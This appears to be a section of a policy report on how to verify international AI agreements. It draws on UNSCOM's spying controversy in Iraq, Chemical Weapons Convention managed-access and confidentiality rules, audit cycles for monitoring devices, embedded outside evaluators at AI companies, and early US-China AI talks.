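Domestic shutdown powers would not reassure a rival either. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order that AI models costing $100 million or more to train be slowed or shut down. Companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Such a law would give Washington this power over its own industry, but Beijing would still depend on Washington's willingness to use it.

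A state could therefore rationally accept a shared switch if it feared the other side's uncontrolled AI more than the loss of its own chips, and if the same licence bound both. Rivals could first try what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. Each government would lock its own chips into an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, for a fixed period, with no way to remove it early. The chips would prove to the other side that the rule was in force, and no foreign government would need a key. If each side promised to renew two months before its commitment expired, a missed renewal would give the other two months' notice that the rule might lapse.

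## Who runs the system, under what rules, and how it is audited

Every verification mechanism needs people to install it, read its results and repair it, and the monitored party has to consider what else those people might be doing. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections to spy on Iraq. Their methods show which operating rules would have made the spying harder.

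### How the inspectors' equipment became a listening post

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and a new Special Commission, UNSCOM, checked the rest. UNSCOM could inspect any site in Iraq without notice. It relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, according to a later plan from the United Nations (2000).

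Two eavesdropping operations were connected to UNSCOM, and its leaders knew about only one of them. Iraq was good at learning where inspectors were going and moving evidence before they arrived, so UNSCOM wanted to listen to the units that hid it. The operation its leaders knew about began in February 1996, according to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). Inspectors in Baghdad used American equipment to monitor radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies, and British and Israeli analysts helped interpret the results. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, and Scott Ritter, who led the UN team, said it threw away anything about Hussein's personal safety.

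Ritter also said that the United States took over the operation in April 1998 and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, called the claim that he had handed over control "completely false". Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington confirmed installing interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. Washington passed UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

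The second operation used UNSCOM's cameras. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) describes a remote monitoring system with 30 cameras at seven sites. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to Baghdad. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The technicians were intelligence operatives, and at least two other people Washington lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

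The evidence for the first operation is strong, because the Clinton administration admitted the main facts. The account of the hidden antennas depends on officials the Post did not name. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence, said it had done everything to support UNSCOM, and would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. Nobody has shown publicly that the intercepts guided the American and British bombing of December 1998, although the targets included the headquarters of organisations UNSCOM had been investigating.

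### What the spying cost the inspectors

The reports of spying appeared in January 1999, after the inspections had stopped. Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the inspectors left just before the bombing. But Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and had used the charge to bar UNSCOM's American employees, as CFR's *Iraq weapons inspections* recounts. The reports made that charge look right and made it much harder for UNSCOM to return.

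Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq*, 1999). By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and UNMOVIC did not begin inspecting until November 2002. In the meantime the CIA reported difficulty assessing Iraq's weapons programmes without access on the ground. Iraq's obstruction was the main cause of the gap, but the monitoring side had weakened its own best source of evidence.

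In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM employ UN staff where possible and buy its equipment independently (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel also wanted written specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, which could easily hide a transmitter. It said governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should receive none in return.

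UNMOVIC adopted most of this. Its staff were UN employees who were not allowed to take instructions from any government. One office received all outside intelligence, and one division installed and maintained all equipment. These rules address the weakness exposed in Iraq better than a promise of secrecy would. UNSCOM's inspectors had already signed contracts never to reveal their data to their governments, but the contracts did nothing about technicians who were working for an intelligence agency.

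### How the chemical industry helped to design its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, needed inspectors to enter private factories because nearly all the chemicals used to make these weapons also have legitimate uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a study for the US Congress, gives the example of a solvent in ballpoint ink that a single chemical step turns into mustard agent. Companies feared that inspectors would take their production secrets.

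The main American chemical trade association, whose 180 members owned over 90% of the country's capacity, decided to help write the treaty banning chemical weapons. It had backed a ban since 1978, partly because its members no longer made chemical weapons and partly because it expected a worse treaty if it stayed out of the negotiations. In 1989 diplomats met companies representing about 95% of world capacity at a conference in Canberra, and an industry group then met negotiators regularly in Geneva.

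Governments also ran national trial inspections and used the results to improve the draft Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991). Australia, for example, submitted a paper on one trial to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1992. Companies ran their own tests of the procedures too, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

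This work produced the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which binds the treaty's inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspected state decides which of its information is confidential. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the factory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly, and a special commission hears disputes between a state and the OPCW.

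Despite these protections, the chairman of a 1997 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the Chemical Weapons Convention warned of industrial espionage. The Senate approved the treaty that spring on condition that no samples taken in the United States would go to laboratories abroad. This condition protects American companies, but it also gives every other country an argument for keeping its own samples at home.

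### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's most useful idea for AI is managed access, which lets an inspected state hide unrelated secrets but still requires it to answer the inspectors' question. This matters most in challenge inspections, which one state can demand at almost any site in another. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site provides the text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

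The inspected state may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains listed chemicals, much as an information barrier shows inspectors only a light instead of the full measurement. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

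At a data centre, the owner could switch off screens, cover the labels on machines and let inspectors pick the halls they enter. Suppose a site has 20 halls and one contains undeclared equipment. Inspectors who choose five halls at random have a 25% chance of finding it on one visit and a 58% chance over three visits. If the owner refuses to open a chosen hall, it could instead offer power records or open the commitments for that hall's traffic.

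The timetable would need to change for data centres. An inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them in. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but a data centre's operator can delete a program in seconds. Managed access would therefore work best where a gateway or another device has already recorded commitments that the owner can't alter.

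Chemical weapons inspections provide only limited evidence that managed access works. By mid-1999, inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants. Routine visits to cooperative companies have worked. But according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, so the rules are untested on a government accused of cheating.

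### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and in 1995 countries began negotiating a protocol to add one. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that changes to the wording could not save it. He argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. American drug makers had opposed routine visits to their plants. That September The New York Times revealed secret American research on defence against germ weapons, which suggests that the government also had secrets to protect.

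Protecting trade secrets during inspections was harder in biology than in chemistry. An inspector visiting a chemical plant can learn a process by looking around, but has to do much more work to reproduce it. A sample of a drug maker's production microbe can contain the whole secret, because a competitor can grow more from it. AI models have the same property, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

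Mahley's two objections, about detection and confidentiality, are useful tests for any AI mechanism. A monitored party can accept some risk to its secrets if the check would catch a cheating rival, but has little reason to accept any otherwise. The negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore publish evidence on both detection and confidentiality, and involve AI companies and data-centre operators before they settle the text.

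### Rules for staff, equipment and data

The inspecting body should employ and pay its own staff, and should not borrow them from intelligence or defence agencies. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* let a state reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, but only before it receives notice of an inspection that person will join. Challenge inspection teams may not include nationals of the accusing or accused state. AI poses a further difficulty because many people who understand the chips have worked for the companies concerned or could later do so. Inspectors' contracts should bar them from joining a competitor for a few years after an inspection.

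The body should also own its equipment and have its own technicians install and repair it. CBS News reported that American agents got into UNSCOM's camera system when UNSCOM changed how it monitored distant sites. Upgrades therefore need as much scrutiny as the first installation. Under the CWC, the inspected state can examine equipment on arrival and turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and let only the inspected side operate the measuring devices. A third party that runs location checks should follow the same rules on staff and ownership.

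The parties can agree in advance on who sees what:

| Information | Monitored party | Inspecting body | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, training data, customers' requests | Keeps them on site | Only agreed programs read them, on site | Nothing |
| Hashes, signed reports, replies to pings | Gets a copy of everything | Sees what each check needs | Nothing |
| Result of each check | Sees it first | Sees it | See a summary |
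| Faults in the equipment | Sees them at once | Sees them at once | See them after a repair |

The right to a copy comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), under which the inspected state can ask for a copy of all the data inspectors gathered about its sites. The copy lets the owner look for anything the inspectors should not have collected.

### Limits on purpose, and a right to stop

The agreement should state the one purpose the data may be used for and forbid all others, including enforcing unrelated sanctions, choosing military targets and helping companies. A general ban is not enough, as UNSCOM's first operation shows. Eavesdropping on Iraq's security services was a reasonable way to find hidden weapons, but it also produced information about Hussein's guards, so an AI agreement should also list the permitted methods. Governments will keep using satellites and spies, but they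 should do so outside the inspecting body. They may pass information to it but not receive any from it.

A ban on using the data for other purposes also needs consequences. If an investigation finds a violation, the body should remove the person or device responsible, tell all the parties, and, in any dispute, disregard anything the misuse produced.

Reciprocal inspections discourage abuse, as the Los Alamos team argued in the case of nuclear instruments. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same duties on every member, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats nuclear-armed states differently. Export controls are not reciprocal, since a cloud company in Malaysia does not inspect the US government. A fair substitute would let the chip buyer's auditors examine the landmark servers and the files kept about the buyer's chips.

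The monitored party also needs a way to stop a device it believes is working improperly, but a party that is cheating would use the same right to hide violations. One answer is to let the monitored party stop messages from leaving while the device keeps recording under both parties' seals. The monitored party would have to give its reason immediately and allow a joint examination within, say, 72 hours. The inspecting body would then receive the delayed records, except anything the examination found improper. The parties could allow each site two such pauses a year and count any more as a refusal.

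The monitored party's right to approve each firmware update should also cover replacement parts, extra landmarks and new programs for analysing old records. Each request should state what the change does and set a fixed time for testing it. An urgent security fix could go in after a shorter review, provided the parties finish the full review within a month and can restore the old version.

### An audit cycle

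Auditing should start before anyone builds the final equipment. Johnston and Warner tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory by trying to defeat them. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they recommend doing this early and repeatedly, because a nearly finished design is usually too costly to change. They also say that the people who promote a technology should not decide whether to use it.

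1. Joint threat list. Each party writes down how the other might cheat or spy, and with what resources. The combined list includes theft by outsiders. Every later test refers to an item on it, and an item without a test stays marked as open.
2. Open attack testing. Experts from both sides get the design documents, working units and several months to break them. One group tries to make a device report falsely, and another tries to get secrets out of it. They test the casing, cables and power supply as well as the software.
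3. Pilot. The parties run the system at one or two sites with data that neither minds losing. Technicians who will operate it report what they find awkward, because people work around awkward procedures.
4. Witnessed installation. Both parties draw the units at random from a common stock, as the nuclear laboratories proposed for jointly designed instruments. They check each unit against the tested version, photograph it and seal it together.
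5. Random re-inspection. The parties open a few devices every month, chosen by a joint draw so that neither can predict which.
6. Published faults. Both parties learn of a fault at once. They repair it, then publish what it was and how long it had existed, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days. The fault goes on the threat list, and the cycle starts again.

If inspectors carry out the fifth step by opening 20 of 400 devices each month, they have a 46% chance of finding a single rigged device within a year and a 71% chance within two. If three are rigged, the chance of finding at least one in the first year is about 84%. Re-inspection thus deters large-scale tampering, but an important site needs more frequent checks than average.

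The seals need particular care, because Johnston and Warner studied hundreds of types and found that most were easy to fake and that the people checking them seldom had the necessary training. They consider an adhesive label or a simple mechanical switch about as good as no tamper detection.

### Separating a malfunction from cheating

Most alarms will be false if cheating is rare. Suppose one site in 1,000 cheats in a given month, and a check catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. Among 100,000 monthly checks there would be 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged a site, the chance that the site was cheating would rise to about 90%. Repeating the test on the same faulty device would add little evidence.

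The CWC deals with ambiguity in stages. Inspectors first ask for an explanation on the spot. They give the state their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing, and it can attach comments to the final report. The director-general then asks for clarification and goes to the executive council, the treaty's governing committee, only if doubts remain. An AI agreement could adapt this sequence:

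1. Preserve the evidence. Both parties receive the same alert at the same moment. The logs and commitments from the period stay sealed, the chips keep running, and neither side makes a public accusation.
2. Ask the owner. It has two days to explain and to produce the data behind the commitments. Ordinary causes such as a failed cable, a software update or a clock error come first.
3. Test the instrument. The parties give it a reference job with a known answer, then replace it with a spare. They take the removed unit to a room where both can watch it and run the same job again.
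4. Use a different kind of evidence. A suspicious gateway record might lead to a memory test or a look at electricity use, because a fault in one device should not affect the other.
5. Visit under managed access. The owner can shield what is unrelated but must offer another way to answer the question.
6. Record a finding. The choices are "malfunction", "unexplained" and "violation", and only the last goes to governments as an accusation.

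The third step usually gives the best clue. If the removed unit shows the fault again on the test bench, the unit is probably faulty. If the spare raises the same alarm, the cause is at the site. If both behave normally, the result is less clear, because a party that was cheating may have stopped as soon as the alarm sounded. The parties then have to rely on the sealed records from before the alarm.

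A party could also disguise cheating as a series of small faults, so the parties should count the unexplained faults at each site. If an honest site averages two a year, it has about a 0.45% chance of seven or more in a year. Among 200 honest sites, about one a year would reach seven by chance. Seven unexplained faults in a year should therefore lead to more frequent inspections and new equipment, but not to an accusation.

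### Checks that reassure without testing anything

Some security measures make people feel safer while doing almost nothing to stop an adversary. Johnston and Warner call this security theatre and list 25 warning signs, including great urgency, promoters who badly want the technology to work, reliance on complexity, and no reviewers who think like hackers. They judged that 16 of the signs often apply to seals and 17 to nuclear information barriers, but only six to the rule that two people must be present for sensitive work.

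They based the scores on their own judgement, and they note that an effective measure can also show some of the signs. They judge information barriers more harshly than the laboratories' demonstrations justify, but they mainly doubt authentication, which was the weak point of those demonstrations.

Several AI verification proposals show warning signs. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to act, and many designs for monitoring devices come from people who want an agreement to succeed. A dashboard that shows no violations proves little if nobody has tried to trigger an alert. An annual form confirming that all the chips are in place doesn't verify where they are.

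Inspectors can test a check by planting violations. They might run a small forbidden job at an agreed test site, or enter a false record, without telling the people who operate the system. To prevent a planted case from becoming a real accusation, they would first give both governments a sealed description of it. If the system catches all of 20 planted cases, the parties can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of similar ones. If it catches all of 60, that limit falls to about 5%.

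### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

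OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements are voluntary and concern the safety of the companies' models, not the location or use of chips. They are still good evidence that a company can let outsiders see valuable secrets without controlling what those outsiders conclude. Scher proposes full-time auditors at high-risk AI organisations under a treaty, and cites the US nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

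The power to redact needs limits, because a company could remove the sentence that matters most. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an earlier review of an Anthropic report on risk, listed the private material METR had seen. This included a version of the report with five passages that the public version left out, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence. That helps readers, but they still can't judge the missing passages.

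An agreement on AI monitoring should let the evaluator say how many redactions a company made and whether any changes the conclusion. Publication delays should have a fixed maximum, such as 30 days, or 90 if publication would expose an unrepaired flaw. A third party with access to the full text should settle disagreements, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's commission does in disputes over leaks. A chip maker could use the same terms to give evaluators chosen by its foreign customers access to its firmware and the systems that hold its signing keys.

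### How far Washington and Beijing have got

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have announced no inspections. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a summit in September led to a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

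Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this. None of these reported commitments mentions verification or is precise enough for an inspector to check.

The incident channel could be useful for verification later. The two governments could use it to report a suspected malfunction and ask for an explanation before either made an accusation. An alarm procedure would have to begin this way. They could also practise on harmless matters, as the chemical negotiators did with trial inspections, by having each side's engineers attack a monitoring device that the other side had built. Neither would require a treaty or access to a working data centre.
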